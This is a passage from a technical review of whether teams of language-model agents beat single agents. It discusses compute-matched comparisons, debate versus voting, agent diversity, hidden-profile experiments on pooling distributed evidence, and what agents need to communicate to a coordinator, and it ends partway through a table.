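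Suppose the company's single agent reads only the contract and loses an average of 4 units per contract, while a team that can also search court records loses 2. The company then gives the single agent the same search tool, and the agent's average loss falls to 2.3 units. Access to court records accounts for 1.7 units of the improvement, and using a team accounts for the remaining 0.3.

### What a matched comparison holds equal

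Under Remark 3, evaluators should give every system the same external signals and the same terminal capacity, which is how much information can reach the final decision-maker. Any extra retrieval, tool output or shared workspace counts as a change in information.

Capacity is easy to match between two teams, because an evaluator can set the same length limit for both final reports. It is harder to match between a team and a single agent, because the single agent's terminal state includes everything it has read. The evaluator could let the team's final agent read the source as well. To test whether the team writes better reports, the evaluator could instead make the single agent write a report of the same length, and have a fresh copy of the model decide from each report.

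Ao and colleagues also say that many reported gains should be read as gains from information unless the comparison controls for both conditions. This goes too far, because an uncontrolled comparison doesn't show what caused the gain. Their two conditions also leave out compute, which affects how well real agents perform, so a fair test has to match that too.

### Equal budgets for thinking

In April 2026, Tran and Kiela compared single agents with teams given the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. They used multi-hop questions, which require linking several facts, from FRAMES and the four-step portion of MuSiQue. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

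The single agent had the whole budget, while the teams divided it among their agents. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps for a series of workers. Another team had two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic working in parallel. In the debate, two agents answered and then criticized each other. In the ensemble, a judge chose one of several independent answers. A fifth team, which worked on separate subtasks in parallel, never had the best average. The table shows average accuracy over the four models and two datasets.

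| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Four roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single agent had the highest average at every budget except 100 tokens, where Tran and Kiela say the models produced no useful reasoning. The budget excludes final answers, so a team that makes several calls can write more text that doesn't count toward it. This may explain part of the team's lead at 100 tokens. At 10,000 tokens, most designs were within a point of each other.

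The budgets were upper limits, so actual token use could differ. With a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 260 as a single agent and 530 as a sequential team. The single agent still scored higher, at 33.1 percent against 28.7, so the unequal token use strengthens the result.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. On MuSiQue, its debates scored 3 to 5 points higher than the standard single agent at every budget from 500 tokens up. Tran and Kiela also tried a prompt that told the single agent to list ambiguities and weigh interpretations before answering. The prompt closed part of the gap at most budgets and all of it at 2,000 tokens, which suggests that the standard single agent stopped too early.

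The team and the single agent also succeeded on different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, both answered 265 of the 1,175 MuSiQue questions correctly, the single agent alone answered another 124, and the sequential team alone answered another 72. Choosing the better answer for every question would have given a score of 39 percent. On the 72 questions, the team had considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent. On the 124, it had often drifted away from the question, and in 23 of those cases the right answer appeared in its reasoning but not in its final answer.

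The sequential team led on badly damaged text when Tran and Kiela masked 70 percent of the tokens and when they used random replacements, but not when they deleted 70 percent.

### Debate and voting

A team that debates and then votes can gain from the discussion or from having several answers to choose from. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the two effects by counting the votes before any discussion. It tested five copies of one model on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and judgments of which response people prefer. In the debates below, every agent saw every other agent's last response.

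| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting did best with both models, and average accuracy fell as the number of debate rounds rose. Voting also used less compute, because each round of debate required another five responses.

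With Qwen, the whole gap between voting and two rounds of debate comes from the arithmetic benchmark, where voting scored 99 percent and debate 76. Both averaged about 73 percent on the other six benchmarks. The results are therefore good evidence that debate adds little to voting, but weaker evidence that a short debate does harm. In a smaller test with a 32-billion-parameter model, debate and voting scored within a point of each other.

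### Why more rounds need not raise accuracy

Choi and colleagues explain these results by modeling debate as a martingale, a random process whose expected next value always equals its current value. In their model, an agent keeps points for each possible answer and chooses each answer with probability proportional to that answer's points. After each round, the agent adds a point for every answer it has seen, including its own.

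Suppose three agents discuss a contract that is in fact sound. Each starts with three points for "sound" and two for "unfit", so it has a 60 percent chance of being right. The first round can go four ways:

| Correct answers | Probability | Each agent's next chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |

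The probability-weighted average of the last column is exactly 60 percent, because the accuracy agents gain after a good first round cancels out what they lose after a bad one. The same calculation applies to every later round, so an agent's expected accuracy remains 60 percent however long the debate lasts.

One round of debate can even lower the accuracy of a majority vote slightly, from 64.8 to 64.2 percent. Voting works because agents make different random mistakes, and discussion makes their mistakes more alike.

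The model leaves out the arguments, since its agents only count answers. If a correct answer came with a more convincing argument and so counted for two points instead of one, expected accuracy in the example would rise to 66.3 percent after one round. Choi and colleagues tested an extreme version of this by making agents keep any correct answer they gave. Qwen then averaged 83 percent after five rounds, but the method requires the answer key. Practical versions that favored the majority's answer reached about 76 percent, slightly below voting alone.

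As more copies of a model vote, the result settles on the model's most common answer, which is wrong whenever the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. Voting reduces the risk of error from random slips but adds no new evidence.

### When agents abandon correct answers

Real debates can lower accuracy, which is worse than the martingale prediction of no expected change. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared each group's vote before and after debate on CommonsenseQA, MMLU and GSM8K. Each group had three agents and debated for two rounds, and the study covered ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

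Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. Many of the changes were small enough to be due to chance, but some were large. On MMLU, the accuracy of a group with one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40 to 28 percent. The largest gain was 5.6 points, for a group with one agent of each kind.

Wynn and colleagues also found that agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. In a martingale, the two kinds of change would balance on average. Agents were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. Telling them they would receive a payoff only for correct answers did not solve the problem, and in many cases they abandoned right answers more often.

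### Debates that do better

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) found in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that the instructions matter a great deal. They had two different models discuss whether a GPT-4 response contained an error, usually with a judge to decide. They measured performance with F2, a score out of 100 that gives more weight to catching errors than to avoiding false alarms.

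GPT-4o-mini alone scored 81.0. When it debated Llama 3.1 70B, with GPT-4o-mini also serving as the judge, the score was 62.1 if each agent had to win, 82.1 if they sought consensus, and 83.5 if they had to supply missing evidence and admit each other's good points. The same two models could therefore do much worse or somewhat better than one agent, depending on their instructions.

The collaborative debate kept its lead when compute was equal. At about 14,700 tokens per case, it scored higher than the most common of 14 answers from either model alone. A vote between the two models leveled off at about 82, even with 28 calls.

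This is the best evidence here that discussion can improve on voting, but the gain is small and the measure is lenient. A system that flagged every response would score 83 if half the responses contained errors. On F1, which weights missed errors and false alarms equally, the collaborative debate beat the better of its two models by about 1.4 points in a single run. The protocol also automatically checked quotations against the source, which may explain part of the gain. When Mistral Small, a weaker partner, replaced Llama, the score fell to 79.4, below that of GPT-4o-mini alone.

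Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, try to break the martingale in two ways. They generate extra answers and start the debate with the most varied selection, so that the right answer is more likely to be present. They also train agents to state their confidence from 0 to 10 and to consider the confidence of others. The reward is based on log loss, so agents do best by reporting their true confidence. If agents are more confident when they are right, correct answers gain influence, as in the example with two points.

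Zhu and colleagues report that these methods consistently beat both ordinary debate and majority voting on six benchmarks, but the methods require extra samples and training. A matched test of whether the debate itself produced the gain would compare them with a voting system that uses the same trained agents and weights their votes by confidence.

### A few different agents against many copies

If copies of a model make similar mistakes, different agents should help more. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, express this as a formula. When agents answer independently, the information added by agent i is

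what its output reveals about the answer − its overlap with earlier outputs

A second copy of an agent may be as informative by itself as the first, but most of what it writes overlaps with the first copy's output. Both terms in the formula assume a reader who already knows the question. An ideal reader could solve a mathematics problem from the question alone, so every agent would add zero information, and the formula is useful only for limited readers.

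To count effective contributions, Yang and colleagues measure how similar the agents' outputs are in meaning. They put the similarities in a matrix, scale its eigenvalues λ to add up to 1, and calculate

K* = 2^H, where H = −Σ λ log₂ λ

For two agents with a similarity of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, which gives a K* of 1.22. K* would be 1 for identical outputs and 2 for completely unrelated ones.

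The main experiment used Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on seven benchmarks. Sixteen copies of one model averaged 65.3 percent when they voted and 65.5 percent when they debated. Two agents with different models and personas, such as "expert mathematician", averaged 67.7 percent with voting and 67.9 percent with debate. Larger mixed groups reached about 77 percent with either method.

The figures for sixteen copies are averages over the three models, so weak models lower them. On a formal logic test, two different agents scored 48.4 percent with voting, compared with 44.4 for sixteen copies of the best model. With debate, the two different agents scored only 38.9 percent, while sixteen copies of Mistral scored 44.4. Personas alone also produced much of the gain. Sixteen Llama agents with different personas scored 54.8 percent with voting, slightly more than a mixed group of the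 same size. Whether two different agents can match sixteen copies therefore depends on the model and the method.

K* predicts accuracy better than the number of agents does, but only roughly. The number of agents and the type of diversity together explained 6.2 percent of the variance in accuracy, and adding K* raised this to 20.9 percent. K* rises with varied mistakes as well as with useful variety. On ARC, a set of school science questions, giving debating agents different personas raised K* from 1.20 to 1.35, but accuracy fell from 81.6 to 81.0 percent.

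Counting variety only among agents with the right answer explained 39.3 percent of the variance. This measure requires the answer key, and part of the relationship comes from the measure's definition, because a group with more correct agents can have a higher count.

### Is an equal number of tokens a fair match?

A limit on thinking tokens does not cover the tokens that agents read. If three agents each read a contract of 40,000 tokens, the team processes 120,000 input tokens, while a single agent processes 40,000. Matching only thinking tokens can therefore favor the team by leaving out this extra compute.

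Holding compute equal can also hide an advantage in speed, because agents can think in parallel. In Tran and Kiela's team with four roles, a budget of 10,000 tokens gave each agent 2,500. The team scored 42.3 percent, close to the single agent's 42.6. If both had used their full budgets, the team could have done most of its thinking in about a quarter of the time. But the single agent scored 42.1 percent with a limit of 2,000 tokens, so lowering its limit would have been an easier way to save time.

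Their data also allow a rough comparison with time held equal. A team of four agents with 500 tokens each scored 39.8 percent, and a single agent with 500 tokens scored 39.0. The team scored less than one point higher with four times the total token budget, even though the comparison leaves out the time needed to combine its work. Parallel agents may save much more time on tasks that involve waiting for searches or test runs, which this study didn't include.

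Some material may be too long for a single agent to read at once. Suppose the company wants to compare 40 contracts of 20,000 tokens each, and its model can hold 200,000 tokens. Eight agents could read five contracts each, but a single agent couldn't hold all 800,000 tokens. It would have to read the contracts in batches and keep notes, which could lose information just as messages between agents can. A fair comparison would therefore let the single agent save notes and return to the files. Kim and colleagues found their largest gains from teams on financial analysis, where agents could divide the sources.

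A context can also be cluttered without being full. Tran and Kiela tested this with Qwen3-30B by adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics. With this one model and a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single agent still outperformed the sequential team, although by less than with clean text.

Systems should be compared at equal use of whichever resource is scarce. A company that pays by the token should compare them at equal total cost, including the cost of input tokens, while one whose customers are waiting should compare them at equal time. Both should test several budgets, because the better system can change with the budget. In Tran and Kiela's study, debate led by 8 points at 100 thinking tokens but trailed by 3 at 1,000.

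## What goes wrong when each agent holds different evidence?

In most of the comparisons so far, every agent had the same evidence, so a team could have done without discussion. Agents have to communicate when each holds facts that the others lack. Experiments on groups of people, done long before language models existed, give reasons to doubt that the amount agents write matters more in that case.

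### Hidden profiles

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. In some groups, every member read all of this. In others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and no two members read the same two. In one version, they also read all of B's good points but only one of the bad ones. B therefore looked best to most members, although the group together had the facts to show that A was better.

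Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The facts everyone shares favor one option, but the facts individuals hold separately would favor another if the group combined them.

Stasser and Titus had warned all the students that others might have different information. Even so, groups with divided information chose A only 18 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for groups whose members had read everything. Discussion did not correct the bias. In the version that favored B, 25 percent of the students preferred A before talking and 20 percent did afterwards.

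This happens partly because a fact known to more people has more chances to come up. Suppose each member has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to all four members then has a 76 percent chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30 percent for a fact known to only one. Stasser and Titus argue that people also tend to mention facts that favor the option they already prefer. A group can therefore talk for a long time and mostly repeat what everyone knew at the start.

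Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, tested whether the amount of discussion affects the decision. Groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on shared information, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Transcript length combines the two amounts, so it does not measure how much unshared information a group discussed.

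### Hidden profiles for language models

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) turns this design into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for groups of agents. In one task, four village leaders must choose whether to evacuate across a bridge to West City, through a tunnel to East Town, or up to North Hill. All four know that both towns are ready to receive people and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, so the hill looks like a poor choice.

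Each leader also knows one fact that the others don't:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which still has an open driveway. An agent that hears only about the truck has little reason to avoid the tunnel, so the group needs all four facts.

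GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks. Li and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-4.1 agents answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time when they had all the facts and at most 20 percent of the time when each had only its own share, before any discussion. They wrote three more tasks by hand and adapted five from studies of people.

They then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. After discussion, the groups averaged 30.1 percent, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents with all the facts. The best groups, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1 percent, but the same model scored 98.1 percent with all the facts. Groups of GPT-5 nano agents did not improve after discussion.

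The agents had two handicaps that a designer could easily remove. Nobody told them that the others had different facts, and their instructions limited each message to one or two sentences. The 30.1 percent result therefore shows how badly agents can do without guidance, and agents that know each other's responsibilities may do much better.

People had similar trouble. On the three handwritten tasks, discussion raised the scores of four-person groups from 12.5 to 38.5 percent, while people given all the facts scored 60.4 percent. Discussion raised the scores of GPT-4.1 groups from 0.8 to 23.3 percent, while the model scored 73.3 percent when given all the facts. GPT-4.1 was therefore better than people at reasoning from the full evidence but worse at combining evidence split across a group.

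### Longer discussions and larger groups

On the same three tasks, Li and colleagues varied the length of the discussion. GPT-4.1 groups scored 10.8 percent after 5 rounds, 20.0 after 10, 23.3 after 15 and 13.3 after 20. The researchers suggest that long discussions can reinforce a wrong consensus, though with so few tasks, the drop at 20 rounds may be due to chance. All four scores were far below the 73.3 percent that the model reached when it had all the facts.

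They also compared groups of different sizes:

| Agents | Tasks | Accuracy before discussion | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 16.7% | 51.4% |
| 4 | 58 | 7.2% | 32.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 11.6% | 18.0% |
| 6 | 5 | 8.7% | 28.3% |
| 7 | 5 | 1.7% | 2.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that failures get worse as groups grow, but groups of six did better than groups of five. Each group size also had its own tasks, with only five tasks for each of the three largest sizes.

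The task was probably also harder for larger groups, because the design gives every agent a fact that the group needs. If each agent independently has an 80 percent chance of mentioning its fact, three agents will mention all their facts 51 percent of the time, but seven agents will do so only 21 percent of the time. The results are therefore a reason for caution about splitting necessary evidence among more agents, but they provide little evidence about adding agents to a group that already has the evidence it needs.

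### Getting the facts into the discussion

To find out whether the agents failed to share the facts or failed to use them, Li and colleagues changed the discussion on 18 tasks. In one version, every agent stated everything it knew in the first round. In another, an extra agent acted as a secretary and summarized the discussion after each round.

A third version had only two rounds of discussion and a final decision. In each round, every agent gave one or two facts relevant to the decision and a reason the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarized the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Their instructions still didn't mention that they held different facts.

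| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two structured rounds | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| All facts stated first | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Both models could nearly always find the answer once the facts were in the discussion, so the main problem was that agents didn't mention them. The secretary could summarize only what the others had already said, which may be why this extra role helped GPT-4.1 so little. Two rounds with the right instructions did far better than ordinary discussion.

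The size of the gains is less certain. In ordinary discussion, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17.3 percent on these 18 tasks, against 55.0 percent on the full benchmark of 65, so the 18 tasks seem to have been unusually hard for groups. The gains would probably be smaller on the full benchmark.

Telling agents to share everything helped less than making them do it. On the three handwritten tasks, that instruction raised GPT-4.1's score to 46.7 percent, and telling the agents that their information differed raised it to 36.7 percent.

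When Li and colleagues told one of the four agents to argue against the others, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3 to 49.2 percent, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 88.9 to 30.6 percent. Gemini's agents were already sharing their facts well, and the dissenter seems to have disrupted this.

### Directing the discussion

*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on HiddenBench and added a controller that chooses the next step in the discussion. After each message, every agent gives its probabilities for the options. The controller uses these probabilities, and estimates of how much the last message repeated or added, to decide whether to have an agent challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, provide a new fact, or speak up after contributing little. It assigns the first two steps to the agent that disagrees most with the group and the other two to the agent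 that has spoken least.

A controller with simple fixed rules scored 83 percent on average across 12 models, compared with about 26 percent when the agents just took turns. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of these models, the controller raised accuracy from 43.1 to 100 percent, so turn-taking was still a poor way to pool evidence with a model from 2026. Removing the controller's step that brings in a quiet agent lowered accuracy more than removing any other step.

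The controller needs extra computation because it tries out possible steps before committing to one. That probably doesn't explain the gain, since a version without these trials did about as well. But all the versions required agents to report their beliefs after every message, so the comparison doesn't hold compute equal.

The controlled groups also scored an average of 13 points higher than single agents that had all the facts. This doesn't contradict Proposition 6, because the single agents were not ideal readers and had no discussion to reduce their excess risk. On a second set of tasks, about group travel, even agents that simply took turns scored 49.8 percent, while single agents with all the facts scored 36.6 percent. A model with the complete evidence is therefore a useful control, but a team can score higher.

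### When accurate probabilities leave out what matters

HiddenBench shows that facts often go missing, but agents can also fail because their messages have the wrong form or because the recipient misuses them. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen separately test the three corresponding requirements, which they call selection (by the sender), sufficiency (of the format) and utilization (by the recipient).

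In one example of insufficiency, two agents check an order. One is told which of two connector types the customer ordered, and the other is told which type the company delivered. Both types are equally likely in each case. Each agent correctly reports a 50 percent chance of a match, whichever type it is told.

If the agents exchange these probabilities, neither learns anything, so both will report 50 percent in every later round. They can settle the question by exchanging the connector types instead, which takes one word from each agent.

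Chu and Shen measure the problem with what they call reporting loss. Let S be the evidence the agents share, U all their private evidence, and P* the exact probabilities that the agents would report, each based on S and its own part of U. The reporting loss is

Δ = I(Y; U | S, P*)

This is posterior distortion under log loss, where H is the agents' complete evidence and M is the shared evidence plus their probabilities. In the connector example, it is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, the largest possible value for a yes-or-no question. The formula assumes that every agent reports its probability perfectly, so the loss comes entirely from the format.

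### When probabilities are enough

Probabilities can also be a perfectly good format. In another task, three agents have to decide whether a machine is faulty. Each sees its own sensor, which is right 70 percent of the time, and all three see the same inspection result. The sensors' errors are independent, so the three probabilities contain everything a reader needs, as long as the reader counts the inspection only once. With n agents, the correct combination is

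logit(P) = Σ logit(Pᵢ) − (n − 1) logit(P_S)

where logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), Pᵢ is agent i's probability, and P_S is the probability based on the shared inspection alone.

Suppose the inspection implies a 75 percent chance of a fault, or odds of 3 to 1. If a sensor also indicates a fault, its agent's odds are 7 to 1. If all three sensors indicate a fault, multiplying the agents' odds gives 343 to 1, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice removes the two extra counts and gives the correct odds of about 38 to 1, or 97 percent.

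Chu and Shen ran their experiments mainly on two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. On the machine task, the corrected formula gave the exact probability in all 32 possible cases with both models.

Combining the agents' probabilities also failed on a fuller version of the connector task, in which the product had to meet capacity and temperature requirements as well. It gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60. Only 18 of the 64 possible combinations of order and product were compatible, so answering "incompatible" every time would have scored about as well as combining probabilities.

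### Does reporting loss predict real losses?

In a more precise test, Chu and Shen gave each of two agents a sensor reading and one bit of a two-bit code. Together, the two bits gave a further clue about the machine, but neither bit was informative alone, so the agents' probabilities could not convey that clue. Chu and Shen varied the reliability of the sensors and the code to create nine settings, with reporting losses from 0 to 0.693 nats. The observed penalty was the log loss from combining the agents' probabilities minus the log loss of a model that read all the facts.

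With Qwen 27B, the observed penalty was within 0.020 nats of the reporting loss in all nine settings. Each setting had two agents sending the same kind of report, so the counts stayed the same while the loss ranged from zero to its maximum.

In three of the settings, an ideal reader of all the facts would have had the same loss, 0.300 nats. These settings show how much the result depends on the model:

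| Reporting loss | Observed penalty, Qwen 27B | Observed penalty, Qwen 9B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.074 nats | 0.069 | 0.375 |
| 0.306 nats | 0.325 | 0.282 |
| 0.393 nats | 0.393 | 0.150 |

With the 9B model, the observed penalty fell as the reporting loss rose. The model's probabilities were often wrong, and even with all the facts its loss was between 0.455 and 0.543 nats instead of 0.300. The table also leaves out the model's invalid answers. When Chu and Shen counted those as errors, combining probabilities did better than reading all the facts in six of the nine settings.

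The close match for Qwen 27B partly reflects the model's accurate arithmetic, because the observed penalty must equal the reporting loss if agents calculate every probability exactly. The experiment shows that, on simple problems, a capable model can come close enough to this ideal for the theory to predict its losses. For a weaker model, excess risk can hide the effect completely.

### When it helps to ask first

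An agent may also have a suitable format but not know which facts to send. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, one agent knows an error code, and a second has a manual that lists whether each of 16 or 64 codes requires service. If the second agent doesn't know the code, it has to send the whole table to be certain of including the right entry, which takes 64 bits for 64 codes. If the first agent sends the code, that takes six bits, and the second agent can answer with one more.

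With a limit of 64 tokens on the messages delivered, asking first gave the right answer in all 100 cases with both Qwen models. Sending as many entries as would fit gave the right answer in 74. Only seven entries fit, and they included the right one in 29 cases, so the reader usually had to guess. When both agents could see the code from the start, both methods gave the right answer in all 100 cases.

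An additional exchange helps here, but how much depends on the format the agents use. Chu and Shen also tried sending the table in hexadecimal, which packs four entries into each character. All 64 entries then fit within the limit, and sending the table without asking was as accurate as asking first. You therefore can't tell from the number of exchanges whether the second message improved accuracy unless you also know the format.

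Asking first also used more computation. With Qwen 27B, it delivered 28 tokens, compared with 61 for the alternative, but the agents processed 12,203 tokens per case instead of 4,680 because asking first took three model calls rather than one.

Some agents failed to ask. Gemma 4 E4B, a small model from Google, left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges, usually by sending an empty message. It scored 35 out of 50 when it was supposed to ask first, compared with 37 when the manual's holder simply sent entries. In the 16 cases where both the code and the right entry reached the reader, it always answered correctly. Raising the token limit didn't solve this problem for Qwen 9B, which omitted the code in 1 of 100 cases at 64 tokens and in 6 of 100 at 1,024.

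Discussion could also keep agents from sharing necessary evidence. On the full order-checking task with Qwen 27B, agents got all 60 cases right when each chose which facts to send without seeing the other's message. When they took turns under the same total limit, they got 53 right. The first agent had three relevant facts but was advised to send at most two within its share of the limit. Every error occurred in a case where a necessary fact was missing, and the model answered all of those cases correctly when it had the complete facts. The errors came from how the procedure divided the limit, so these results don't show that taking turns is harmful in itself.

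### When the reader has everything it needs

Chu and Shen tested utilization with a manual of 1,024 entries. In hexadecimal, the whole manual and the error code took at most 251 tokens, and the reader received both in every case. Qwen 27B still answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. With a reasoning limit of 32,768 tokens instead of 4,096, it answered all 25 correctly from the same messages.

Posterior distortion was zero in both tests because the messages determined the answer. The three errors were excess risk, and more reasoning removed them. The error rate is very uncertain with only 25 cases. Still, the example shows why a complete message doesn't guarantee a correct decision.

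Asking first also got all 25 cases right and delivered only 28 tokens, but it used about eight times as much computation as sending the full table with the smaller reasoning allowance. A short message can therefore be easier for the reader to use even when a longer one contains the same answer. Which method is most efficient depends on whether messages or reasoning use more of the system's resources.

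In these experiments, the researchers could separate the three problems unusually well because they could calculate the correct probability in every case. They did this with artificial tasks, small open models and very structured messages. A program copied the facts that an agent selected, so agents could not misquote or blur them the way agents did with the customer's discount in the study by Ma and colleagues. Agents that write freely may fail in all three ways at once, which would make the causes harder to tell apart.

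### Evidence from real documents

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied distributed evidence in *TeamGym*, using tasks they built from contracts, company filings, medical papers and software code. For each task, they looked for a set of pivotal facts that settles the decision only if every fact is included. In a task to calculate payroll tax, for example, one pivotal fact is George's payment of $5,012.

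The study tested eight models in three conditions. In the first, one agent received all the pivotal facts. In the second, each member of a team received one pivotal fact, and a coordinator questioned the members one at a time before making the decision. In the third, the members received excerpts from the documents and had to find the pivotal facts themselves. The success rate fell by an average of 22.9 points from the first condition to the second, and by another 19.9 points from the second to the third.

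The second drop fits Chu and Shen's point about selection, since an agent has to recognize that the $5,012 matters before reporting it. The first drop is harder to interpret because the coordinator had to run the discussion as well as make the decision, so the 22.9 points include any effect of that extra work. Park and colleagues also used only tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once with all the pivotal facts, which favors the single agent.

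On financial tasks, letting the members speak in turn worked better than having a coordinator question them, especially when one member held nearly all the pivotal facts. The gap narrowed when the coordinator asked broader questions or none at all. A narrow question can keep an agent from mentioning a fact that the coordinator doesn't know to ask about.

More messages did not reliably bring out more evidence. On the tax tasks, decisions improved when Park and colleagues withheld the messages of agents that had documents but no pivotal fact. In a separate experiment, they trained agents with a reward that depended only on the final decision. The trained agents took part more often, which brought more pivotal facts into the discussion on one set of financial questions but not on another set that had been kept out of the training.

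## Can two equally short and accurate reports leave different amounts of work?

In most of the experiments so far, the agent that made the decision knew only what the others told it. Some working systems are less restrictive. Anthropic suggests that subagents save their work in external storage and send the lead agent a short reference to it, which avoids a "game of telephone". The lead agent can then open the original when a summary leaves something unclear.

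In the March 2026 version of the paper by Ao and colleagues, the last agent had to decide from whatever terminal state it received. The October revision keeps the title but studies a coordinator that can return to the source records before it completes a plan. A report can then help by settling the decision immediately or by showing the coordinator where to look. The revision judges a report by the complete decisions it supports and by "the cost of finishing its unresolved cases". It treats report length, local prediction accuracy and immediate task completion as insufficient measures.

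The recovery cost is the work of returning to the records to settle an open decision. Posterior distortion can't replace it as a measure, because a coordinator that keeps reading until it is certain ends with zero distortion whatever the reports contained. The reports then differ only in how much the coordinator still had to read.

The revision builds on an older problem in information theory. In *Source Coding with a Side Information "Vending Machine"*, Permuter and Weissman (2009) studied compressed messages whose recipient can take actions to get extra information. They found that always choosing the action that gives the "best" extra information is generally not optimal, even with no limit on the cost of actions. The best choice depends on how well the extra information complements the message.

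### Two calendars and sixteen time slots

Proposition 1 of the revision describes reports that look equally good when judged separately but leave different amounts of work. Suppose two people need to meet, and each has one free slot out of 16. The slots form a grid with four days as rows and four times as columns. Each of two specialist agents knows a different person's free slot and can send the coordinator one of four messages. The coordinator has to name the shared slot or establish that there is none. It can check the calendars, but each check reveals only whether one person is free in one slot.

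If both specialists report the row and the rows differ, no meeting is possible. If the rows match, four slots remain. The coordinator can check them one by one in the first person's calendar. After three negative answers, it knows the fourth slot is the free one, but it still has to check that slot in the second person's calendar, so it may need four checks.

If one specialist reports the row and the other reports the column, only one slot fits both reports. The coordinator checks whether the first person is free then and, if so, whether the second person is too, so it can always finish within two checks. If both specialists reported the row instead, a coordinator limited to two checks would find the shared slot in at most three-quarters of the cases that have one.

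In both arrangements, each report names one of four equally likely rows or columns, so it carries two bits. It also leaves four equally likely slots for the person it describes. Any score calculated from one report at a time, such as its length or how well it predicts that person's free slot, is therefore the same in both arrangements.

This is a reason not to score reports separately, but it is not an objection to posterior distortion, which uses everything the coordinator receives. Suppose the two people share a free slot half the time, and otherwise all pairs of different slots are equally likely. The correct answer is the shared slot if there is one, and "none" otherwise.

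| Reports | Joint distortion | Average checks | Most checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row and row | 1.39 bits | 1.95 | 4 |
| Row and column | 1.00 bits | 1.60 | 2 |

Joint distortion ranks the two arrangements correctly here, but the ranking can change if shared slots are rare. If the two people's free slots are independent, they match only one time in 16, and two row reports rule out a meeting in three-quarters of all cases. The coordinator then needs an average of 0.81 checks with two row reports and 1.25 with a row and a column. Distortion again agrees with the average, but the difference is small, with 0.33 bits for two row reports and 0.34 for a row and a column. Two row reports can still leave four checks in the worst case, so a company that has to guarantee a quick answer might prefer a row and a column.

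### A good first answer that leaves a long search

Theorem 4 is a more serious problem for posterior distortion. Suppose one specialist knows which of ten machines are working, and each machine is equally likely to be working or broken. Another specialist knows which of 1,024 shelves holds a spare part. Together they can send the coordinator only ten bits, enough to report the state of every machine or the shelf number, but not both.

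The coordinator then receives one request. In 21 of 22 cases, it is about a randomly chosen machine, and in the remaining case, it is for the spare part. A check of the records shows either whether one machine works or whether the part is on a particular shelf.

If the specialists report the machines, the coordinator can answer every question about them immediately. When someone wants the spare part, it has to guess and is almost always wrong, so it fails in about 4.5 percent of all cases. Ao and colleagues prove that no ten-bit report has a lower immediate failure rate, but finding the part may take 1,023 checks.

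If the specialists report the shelf, the coordinator can always find the part but has to guess whether a machine works. Without checking, the coordinator fails in about 48 percent of cases. One check is enough to settle any question about a machine.

| | Machines reported | Shelf reported |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate failure rate | 4.5% | 47.7% |
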